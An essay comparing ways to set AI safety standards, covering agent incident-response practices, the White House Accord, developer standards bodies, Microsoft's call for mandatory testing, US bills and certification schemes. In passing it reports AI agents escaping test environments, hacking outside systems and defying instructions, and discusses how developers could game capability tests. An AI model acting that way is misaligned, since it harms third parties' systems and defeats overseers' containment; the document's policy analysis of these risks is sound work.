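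Other advice is specific to agents. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses frequently, so a badly configured server that a human employee would never notice becomes a serious risk. Developers should decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios and automate the response, because an agent can do a lot of damage while staff look for the right manager. They should also have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them, run drills, and open a channel for outsiders to report that an agent has reached them.

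The later practices cover detecting and responding to an incident. Developers should monitor for unexpected activity and check that the monitors work. When something goes wrong, they should preserve the evidence, shut the activity down, and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. They should then coordinate with the people affected, notify the government, and publish information about what happened.

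An auditor could check much of this, such as whether a developer has a list of approved addresses or records of a drill. The advice on severity is harder to apply. NIST, NSA and CISA tell each organisation to set its own scoring for incidents and near misses, and they list severity scores as a subject for future work. Some of the practices depend on an incident's severity, so two companies could have the same escape and reach different conclusions about what to do.

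The document appeared about five months after a NIST workshop on incident management attended by more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists new resources to help developers prepare for incidents as an area for future work. If the workshop did feed into the practices, the process was much faster than a committee could manage and involved a far wider range of people than a single company could consult.

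### How the two versions differ

UK AISI proposes to tell frontier developers which practices they need most, while the US initiative has industry lead on standards for agents, with the government centre helping. The two approaches differ less in practice, since three US agencies wrote the incident practices under their own names and UK AISI calls its programme a contribution to the industry's effort.

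The British and American efforts differ more clearly in purpose. The British commitment concerns the secure and transparent development of the most capable systems. The American initiative covers agents in everyday commerce. NIST wants people to adopt these agents with confidence, and it wants the agents to work securely with one another. The initiative is also meant to strengthen US influence abroad, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to collaborate with leading American developers. These aims give American companies a good reason to take part, but they may make other countries suspicious, since a standard that suits American products could shut out competitors.

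Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that UK AISI could be an honest broker because it has strong technical staff and does not belong to either AI superpower. Their argument has some merit, although many of the models the institute most needs to access belong to American companies.

The US institute, CAISI, has a procedural advantage over UK AISI because it sits inside an agency with an established routine for publishing guidance. UK AISI is a research organisation and has to rely on others to turn its advice into a formal standard.

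### Dependence on goodwill

The main objection to institutes leading on standards is that a body that depends on developers' goodwill will write standards that developers will accept. UK AISI relies on that goodwill for early access to new models, which it lost for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House intervened.

This dependence can affect a standard without anyone making a threat. Suppose the institute's staff want to recommend that developers stop training for two weeks after any serious control incident. They know that the pause would cost a company millions of pounds, and that they will be asking the same company for access to its next model in the spring. They might settle for advice to "review containment before resuming". The published advice would look sensible, and the public would never learn that the staff had wanted a two-week pause.

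British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee raised a similar concern in November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They called the institute's work invaluable, but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. They also insisted that the government should decide which risks society accepts, because it answers to Parliament. On that view, UK AISI could decide how to measure a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, but ministers would have to decide how much ability is too much. Supporters of institutes can accept this division fairly easily, although it leaves ministers to settle the most contested part of a standard, the acceptable level of risk.

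UK AISI implicitly answers the objection by offering expertise to an industry-wide effort. Developers have to carry out the practices, so advice they helped shape is more likely to be workable and to be used. This is a fair point about feasibility, but it partly concedes the objection, because companies that help shape advice can also weaken it.

The institute's publications are a better defence. Its report on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks can't have been welcome at OpenAI. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended AI systems, and it has tested the monitoring inside frontier companies and written about the problems that remain. A body anxious to please developers would probably have said less. Still, the institute's candour about test results is only modest evidence that it would hold firm on standards, because a demanding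 standard can add cost and delay to every model a company trains, whereas a critical test result embarrasses the company once.

Government purchasing gives testing institutes influence that does not depend on access. CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, which handles procurement for US federal agencies, to support evaluation of AI at the buying stage for a programme named USAi. A company that wants a government contract has a reason to meet the government's standard whatever it thinks of the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a related role for UK AISI, which would help set requirements for British firms that evaluate AI for critical infrastructure. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met them.

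They acknowledge that this would take the institute beyond its current role as a security research body and require a political decision to widen its mandate. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff. Researchers who are drafting procurement requirements have less time to test models, and experience of testing is the main reason for wanting an institute to write standards.

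## The case for standards led by AI developers

A testing institute usually gets a frontier model shortly before release, whereas the developer's staff have worked with it since training began. They know what data went into it, which safeguards failed during development and what the monitors recorded. Much of this knowledge never leaves the company, and supporters of developer-led standards think the people who have it should write the rules.

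Developers can also put a new rule into effect immediately. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines on what a developer should document before it continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). They cover technical safeguards, daily operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI's long-term aim is a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but it concedes that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of those industries. Still, it could apply the guidelines to its next training run and revise them a month later, when an ISO committee would still be looking for experts.

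Developers also have a selfish reason to want their rivals to be careful. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed US officials with its ability to carry out cyberattacks. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to its new model at the government's request, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both companies called the measures excessive. If worries about what models might do could lead to such measures, a serious accident at one company would probably lead to harsher ones for all of them. But a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to less careful competitors, so it has good reason to want rules that they follow too.

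This reasoning has limits, because a developer suffers only part of the harm from an accident, whether a rival's or its own, and the public suffers the rest. A company may also know about a danger and fail to act on it. Basu cites a September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### The White House Accord

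That report came out on 29 September, the day President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. No Chinese developer signed, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 competes with the best American models.

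The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it. The signatories start from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and each promises "four layers of controls and audits". One precaution that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend, a gateway that lets an agent in training reach only approved addresses, can illustrate how the layers fit together. The example is realistic because, according to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting onto the internet from test environments and entering other organisations' systems without permission.

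The first layer is internal controls. Companies are to monitor what their models can do, and whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended, both in training and after release. The Accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch, and companies must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. This layer also includes the gateway and an alarm that goes off when an agent tries to reach an address that is not on the approved list, as well as an engineer on call day and night to answer the alarm.

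In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults. Its members might have an agent try a forbidden address, then time the engineer's response. This is close to what other industries call internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. A chief audit executive proposes what to examine, and the board approves the plan. The auditors report directly to the board, so a manager whose controls have failed will find it harder to hide the result.

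Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance. Checking the gateway is a system audit. A model audit might test whether filters reliably block requests for help with a weapon, and a governance audit might examine whether the safety committee can actually stop a release. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date the fastest. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last. A company that wanted to satisfy the second layer cheaply could therefore mostly audit its own committees and learn little about its models.

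How often the team conducts audits also matters. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major frontier models come out about every 110 days, so a developer with an annual audit could release three between audits. They discuss quarterly, ad hoc and continuous audits as alternatives, all of which take more of developers' time.

The third layer requires each company to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are working. The outsider might repeat the gateway test with its own methods. Doing that well would require logs, code and interviews with staff, and greater access would increase the risk of a leak. This layer could be an advance. In late 2025 Gomez and colleagues found that developers were already paying outsiders to test particular capabilities and safeguards, but saw little evidence that anyone was checking a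 company's overall governance or its compliance with its own safety framework. The Accord does not settle who is competent to do this work.

The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. A committee like this could have asked OpenAI's executives why they were ignoring warnings, provided the warnings reached it. Its members would also have to be willing to overrule the chief executive. Gomez and colleagues note that it is difficult to keep auditors independent in fast-moving companies that their founders still lead. At Meta, for instance, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

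All of this is sensible, and a company that did it thoroughly would be safer. But the Accord has no pass marks and does not specify how much an auditor may see. The four layers also include no duty to publish anything, so an insurer with a chatbot built on one of these companies' models might never learn that an auditor had found a fault.

The Accord also sets no penalties for breaking it and names no one to enforce it. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, compared it to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises the President on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", whereas Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. Until then, only conscience and reputation bind the signatories,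 so the Accord's effect depends on whether AI companies keep promises of this kind.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. This is the part of the Accord closest to writing standards, though at signing it was only a plan to meet.

### OpenAI's plan for international standards

A week earlier, on 21 September, OpenAI had published a more developed plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Its two main parts are a mechanism to make national and international standards for frontier AI complement each other, and a set of common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. OpenAI wants the United States to lead. It is particularly concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

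OpenAI's plan gives government institutes a large role. According to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, the company recommends that AI safety institutes around the world help set standards through the US centre at NIST. This is close to the institute-led view, but the two views still differ on who writes the first draft of a standard and who can refuse to follow the final version.

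OpenAI also wants countries to classify incidents in the same way, whether they happen in a test or in the real world. US and Chinese officials had just discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, which will not work if they disagree about which incidents are serious. The incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October did not meet this need, because they left each organisation to devise its own severity scores.

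OpenAI has said that it will work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". In *AI progress and recommendations*, it compares shared safety standards to building codes and fire standards. The comparison supports involving developers in writing the standards, since builders and engineers know a great deal about how buildings fail and their knowledge goes into the codes. But it also supports legal enforcement, because in most places a builder who ignores the code can't legally let anyone move in.

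### A self-regulator for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a middle course between voluntary promises and legislation, in which a US standards body would test the most powerful models before release. Its board would include independent technical experts, and the federal government would oversee it. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Industry would provide most of the money, because good testers and large amounts of computing power are expensive.

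Hassabis likened this body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets rules for its members and can discipline them. It is private and industry-funded, but its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government regulator of US financial markets. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

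Suppose a broker trades needlessly in a customer's account to earn commission. FINRA can demand the brokerage firm's records, fine the firm, and bar the broker from working for any FINRA member. The bar works because US law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to join FINRA, so a barred broker has hardly any other firms to move to.

AI developers are not required to join a private AI authority. If the authority expelled a company for releasing a model without testing it, the company could keep selling the model. To work like FINRA, the authority would need compulsory membership, a right to inspect models and incident records, and the power to delay a release or impose a fine. It would also need a public agency above it to approve its rules and hear appeals. Most of this would probably require an act of Congress.

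The Trump administration considered creating an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, Claims Journal reported in July, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still went ahead with work on a standards body, which OpenAI confirmed on 15 September. By late September the three planned to launch it without government oversight, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not set out any enforcement powers for it.

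Government may yet return to the project. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton, who leads the force, used to chair the SEC and so knows FINRA well. Daws describes the force's job as putting the Accord into practice, and adds that Clayton might allow the industry to set up a self-regulator (*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). Permission alone would not give such a body FINRA's powers.

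The three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It does not appear to have started work by early December, and at the end of November OpenAI was still proposing a "starting point" for shared standards.

Some of the strongest criticism has come from Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer. Its chief executive accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. A rule requiring $20 million of testing for every model, for instance, might be a minor expense for Google but ruin a start-up. Cohere has its own interests as a competitor of the companies it accuses, but standards written by those companies could still harm smaller developers.

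Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, also worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies. Steele draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory organisations can have a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. FINRA is evidence for this view, since its authority depends on the SEC, the regulator above it. The companies' September plan would copy FINRA's relationship with its members but not its relationship with the SEC.

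### The dispute over perplexity

Developers would have to agree on what to measure before they could hold one another to a limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show at each new threshold that its safeguards were adequate before going further. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as one way to tell when a model has reached a threshold.

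Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each word that came next. If those probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three successive words, their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, the geometric mean, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this mean, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words.

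Perplexity is appealing because a computer can calculate it on any text without graders or expert questions. The score also tends to improve steadily as developers use more computing power and data. It does not become obsolete as a fixed set of questions does, because there is nearly always room to improve a model's predictions a little.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

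The last point is probably the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers or running a long project without making it any better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article. A developer that had reached an agreed perplexity limit could stop improving its model's predictions, put the computing power into reinforcement learning, and produce a far more dangerous model that still complied. The limit would then encourage the industry to use training that makes models more capable in ways perplexity doesn't measure.

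A smaller problem is that companies differ in how they divide text into tokens, the words or parts of words that models read. Suppose two models each give a passage a total probability of one in 2⁴⁰, so they predict it equally well. If one divides the passage into 10 tokens, its perplexity per token is 2⁴, or 16. If the other divides it into 20, its perplexity is 2², or 4, and it looks much better. Testers can solve this by calculating the score per character. They would also have to keep the passages secret, because a model that had seen them in training would predict them unusually well.

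Kaplan's objections do not rule out perplexity altogether. OpenAI proposed to use it alongside other tests, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI's first proposed safety check, on how well people can monitor a model, is even less settled, because the company has not specified the threshold or how a developer would pass.

In one respect, the exchange is fairly good evidence for the developer-led view, because within four days two rivals had proposed a measure, criticised it in technical detail and published data that no outsider could have produced. But each company may sincerely prefer a measure that happens to suit the way it trains models, and nobody has the authority to choose between them. An institute that had tested both companies' models could at least check which measures best predicted dangerous behaviour.

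### What competitors may agree on

Even if the companies agreed, the agreement might be illegal. On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support. Six days later chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public statements amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will have to show that the companies actually agreed, not just that their leaders expressed similar opinions.

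The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They usually judge technical standards more leniently, by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. If the six signatories of the Accord agreed on a common scale for the severity of incidents, the benefits would be obvious and the harm slight. A shared method of testing for biological risks would probably be safe too. An agreement not to train models beyond a certain capability might do the most to slow a dangerous race, but it carries much more legal risk, because a court could see it as competitors jointly holding back a better product.

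Safety is not an automatic defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. Developers who argued that competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

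The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives some antitrust protection to bodies that write voluntary standards. Courts must weigh the benefits of their work, and a body that notifies the government in advance has to pay only a plaintiff's actual losses, not the usual three times that amount. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. An authority run by three large developers alone would struggle to meet these conditions. The Act also protects only the standards body, not the companies that take part in it.

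Government supervision can offer stronger protection from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commission rates, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. An AI authority under a federal regulator might be able to make a similar argument if Congress gave the regulator comparable powers. A purely private authority could not make that argument, so the three companies may have made their plan harder to defend in court by dropping federal oversight, even if they also made it quicker to launch.

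Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers can discuss safety, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker to issue and easier to correct, and would not give companies a general licence to coordinate. The Justice Department already has a procedure in which companies describe a plan and officials state whether they currently intend to challenge it. However, a favourable answer does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the chatbot subscribers from suing.

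## The case for mandatory standards and testing

Developers that agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. A legislature can order all of them to slow down without that legal risk, and its order also applies to companies that would never have joined a voluntary scheme.

### The least careful developer

Suppose five companies train frontier models. Four are careful, and each has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The fifth cuts corners and has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 13.5%. If the four careful companies adopted a voluntary standard that halved their own risk, the total would only fall to about 11.8%. A law that instead cut the fifth company's risk to 1% would bring the total down to 4.9%.

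These numbers are only illustrative, but the same thing happens whenever one company is much riskier than the rest. The company that most needs to change also saves the most by staying out of a voluntary standard. Companies that join can later leave, and they will be most tempted to leave when a competitor is about to release a better model.

A coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen argued for binding rules in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition cited that summer's incidents involving AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers. It wanted the government to set enforceable safety standards and independent auditors to examine models, whether or not developers agreed. It accepted that voluntary agreements had made companies more open, but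 said the companies still decided how much to reveal, so neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether a developer was keeping its commitments.

National law also has limited reach. Congress could stop a Chinese developer from selling an untested model in the United States, but it could not stop the company from training the model in China or posting it online for anyone to download. If the least careful developer is abroad, a US law might do little about the largest risk.

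### Microsoft's proposal

On 8 December 2026, Microsoft asked Congress to pass a bipartisan law of this kind in the first half of 2027. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that AI systems had defied instructions during the year and that technology was moving faster than society's ability to keep people safe (Smith, *AI safety can't wait*, 2026).

Microsoft's white paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes compulsory government testing only for models at the "true frontier", whose abilities may be new and whose risks experts understand least. For example, if a developer trained a model clearly better than anything on the market, the developer would test it thoroughly and qualified outside assessors would examine it independently. Government testers would then look for the most serious dangers before release, using sensitive information that private assessors may not have. Less advanced models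 would get less outside scrutiny.

The government would set the standards for safety and robustness. Microsoft advises it to build on existing industry practices and involve industry experts from the start, but to keep the final say over requirements and important decisions. Companies would have a more limited role than in the developer-led plans, although the first drafts of the rules might be much the same.

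If the tests found a problem, officials could first ask for more information, stronger safeguards or conditions on the model's release. In serious cases, they could restrict access to computing power or bring the technology under stronger public control. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) reports that Microsoft also wants officials to have explicit legal authority to halt or delay a release.

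According to *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026), Smith would ban private companies from building AI designed to break encryption and from letting AI systems improve themselves with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight. The white paper is more cautious and calls for an evidence-based conversation about whether to ban the most dangerous capabilities.

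The plan's treatment of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is less clear. Constantin reports that Microsoft wants to leave them out of government testing to protect smaller developers. KBY Technologies reports that the exemption would cover only open-weight models below the frontier. The narrower exemption makes more sense, since a developer can't recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copies.

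### What Microsoft stands to gain

Microsoft trains its own models and is one of the three major US cloud providers, along with Amazon and Google. Its plan would require cloud companies to check who their customers are and flag suspicious activity, which Smith has proposed before, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). Microsoft already checks some of its AI customers, so the rule would probably cost it less than a small competitor starting from nothing. It has also had agreements since May 2026 for the US and UK institutes to test its models, according to its announcement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026). Compulsory tests at the "true frontier" might apply mainly to Microsoft's rivals, depending on how its own models ranked.

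A clear law would also make government decisions easier to predict. In July, after the government's abrupt moves against Anthropic and OpenAI, Smith complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules (Stan, *Brad Smith*, 2026). A company planning to spend billions on data centres might well prefer strict, published rules to unpredictable decisions by officials.

Still, parts of the plan could hurt Microsoft. Smith suggested on television that by 2029 or 2030 the computing power for the most advanced AI might belong in a national laboratory instead of a company like Microsoft. He has held similar views since at least 2023, when he called for a new agency to license AI models. Microsoft's interests are a good reason to read the details closely, especially the exemptions and the rules for cloud customers, but they don't settle whether compulsory testing is a good idea.

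### Powers to test, and evidence to check

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, made a broader case for legal powers in 2024. In *Safety first?*, it argued that UK AISI depended too heavily on companies' cooperation, and that testing a model in isolation could not establish whether products built on it were safe. It wanted AISI and other regulators to have a legal right to see models, training data and documentation, and the power to block unsafe releases. It also wanted AISI to work with the regulators of particular industries so that tests reflected how people use AI.

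Under Microsoft's plan, government testers might check whether the model underlying the insurer's chatbot could help someone write a computer virus, but nobody would have to check whether the chatbot misstates flood cover. Under the Ada Lovelace Institute's version, a financial regulator could demand evidence about the chatbot itself, with technical help from UK AISI.

In February 2025, however, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, focused it on security and dropped bias from its remit. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected to the change. His organisation was by then defending the range of risks that the government's institute studied, as well as asking for stronger powers.

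A law could still produce tests that outsiders cannot check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises this problem with the voluntary US scheme that President Trump created by executive order in June. Under it, the director of the NSA sets a classified standard for models' cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. Those models can then go to the government for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, get early access. Nobody outside the agencies involved can tell if the NSA's test is badly designed.

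The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings and the right experts, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The scheme currently lacks criteria for choosing trusted partners, and NIST would publish them.

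This is a good way to keep assessors independent of developers, but it does less to keep them independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and the centres already work closely with the agencies whose methods they would check. The Federation does not ask Congress to make the scheme compulsory. Its proposals would be more important if the scheme were compulsory, since a company could not opt out of a test it disagreed with.

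### The bill that one senator stopped

On 29 September 2026, the day six executives signed the White House Accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would make safety reviews mandatory. This procedure saves weeks of debate but fails if a single senator objects. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected.

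The objection was consistent with Cruz's 2025 proposal to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. But the objection is poor evidence of what the rest of the Senate thought, because no other senator had to vote. Warner promised to keep pushing, though he did not expect Congress to return until after the November elections.

Other senators had been negotiating a separate bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders wanted states to stay free to go further than Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September.

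Lawmakers who favour compulsory testing also disagree about who should do it. In July Warner had introduced a different bill, the Secure AI Development Act, which would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market, and would create an AI risk board at NIST. A company that refused to comply would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley had proposed putting the Energy Department in charge of testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). At those minimum rates, a company that refused for a year would pay $36.5 million under Warner's July bill, which a large developer might decide it could afford, and $365 million under Hawley's.

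In the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bipartisan safety bill in November. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

### The case for waiting

Opponents of mandates worry that a law would require developers to use tests that work poorly and take a long time to replace. Something similar happened in the EU, which until 2017 measured cars' fuel consumption with a laboratory test last updated in 1997. Manufacturers learned to do well on the test, and the gap between official figures and the fuel drivers used grew from roughly 10% to about 40%. An AI test could become outdated within months, and developers would have just as much reason to train for it.

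Compulsory testing would also take time and cost money, and the expense would be harder on start-ups than on large companies. Warner's 21 days would take up nearly a fifth of the roughly 110 days between major frontier models, though developers could work on the next model while they waited. The delay would hold back useful improvements as well as dangerous ones. Hospitals, for instance, would have to wait longer to use a new model that was much better at finding security flaws. KBY Technologies reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia supports the argument that slowing down would help China.

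The Trump administration has generally opposed AI regulation. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called AI too important to smother in bureaucracy at such an early stage. KBY Technologies, relaying earlier press reports, says the administration would probably veto a bipartisan AI bill. Yet the administration used export controls against Anthropic in June. Without a testing law, developers may therefore still face sudden restrictions and have less idea of what would satisfy officials.

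Smith offers drug regulation as a model, and its history suggests that a law doesn't have to wait for perfect tests. Congress first required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety in 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed about 100 people. The British streptomycin study that helped establish the modern randomised trial came ten years later, and Congress did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962. The 1938 law was useful despite its crude methods. But regulators could judge a drug for a particular disease and dose, whereas a frontier model may have millions of uses.

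### What a law would have to specify

A testing law has to define which models it covers. Developers need to know before release whether a model is covered, so the definition must be more precise than "the true frontier." Legislators often use the amount of computing power that went into training, because companies can measure it. But training becomes more efficient over time. If developers needed half as much computing power each year to reach the same ability, then after three years a model trained with an eighth of the threshold amount could be as dangerous as one at the threshold had been, yet escape testing. An agency could update the threshold, but it would need good measurements of capability to know when.

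Deciding which result should stop a release is harder still. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft from the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, defines acceptable protection against catastrophic risk in words, relative to the anticipated benefits of frontier AI. That may suit a statute, but a tester still has to turn it into a decision. For instance, no current standard specifies how much uplift is too much, and NIST's guidance on measuring uplift is still a draft.

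The law would also have to cover training, since an agent can do damage before there is a finished model to test. Congress could require developers to report such incidents, and Microsoft wants it to. But if companies kept their own severity scales, as the US agencies now allow, a company could avoid reporting an incident by rating it as minor.

These gaps are a strong argument against writing particular tests or scores into a statute, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to give testers access, keep records and report certain clearly defined events, such as an agent breaking into another company's network. A legislature could require those things now and let an agency set technical limits as the tests improve.

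A government that required testing would still have to decide what happens when a test is inconclusive, which will be common while the methods are immature. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could sell a new drug after a waiting period unless the government objected. Since 1962, it has needed the government's approval. Smith's comparison with today's drug regulator suggests the second rule, but a power to halt dangerous models could work like the first. If testers can't tell whether a model is dangerous, the company could release it under the first rule but not the second.

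## The case for independent auditors and certifiers

Microsoft wants government testers to concentrate on the most advanced models. Somebody would still have to check the thousands of products that banks, hospitals and insurers build on those models. Testing institutes don't have the staff to do this, and developers often don't know what their customers have built. Supporters of independent auditing want private firms to do it for a fee, with the state checking that they are competent and honest.

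This arrangement could grow with demand. Britain already had more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in 2024, worth about £1.01 billion a year to the economy, according to DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Independent firms made up a fairly small part of that market. If 200 such firms each checked 50 products a year, they would cover 10,000 products, and the government would need to supervise only the 200 firms. An assessor that had examined 50 chatbots would also recognise common faults that an insurer with one chatbot might miss.

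### From standard to certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, has the most developed system of this kind. ISO and IEC wrote the standard but leave certification to commercial certifiers. If the insurer applied, auditors would first read the insurer's AI policies and risk assessments to see whether it was ready for a full audit. They would then interview staff and sample records to find out whether the insurer did what its documents described.

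The insurer would have to correct any serious failing before receiving a certificate, which normally lasts three years. The auditors would return at least once a year for a shorter check, called a surveillance audit, and carry out another full audit before the certificate expired.

Accreditation bodies check certifiers. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) uses ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for firms that certify management systems. In July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 added requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems (ISO, 2025). Accreditors also watch certifiers conduct real audits. By September 2025, UKAS was doing this in Britain, the US, China and India. Seven certifiers were then close to accreditation, and another 12 had applied.

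Accreditors in different countries recognise one another's work through an international body. Until the end of 2025 this was the International Accreditation Forum, which has since closed and directs visitors to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, according to IAF's *Global Growth*. An insurer in London can therefore place some trust in a certificate from an unfamiliar auditor in Shanghai.

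A firm can also sell certificates without accreditation, so a careful buyer will look for the accreditor's mark as well as the certifier's. The certifier BSI, part of the same organisation as Britain's national standards body, described the market as "becoming crowded" when it announced its British and Dutch accreditations in November 2025.

### What the auditors check

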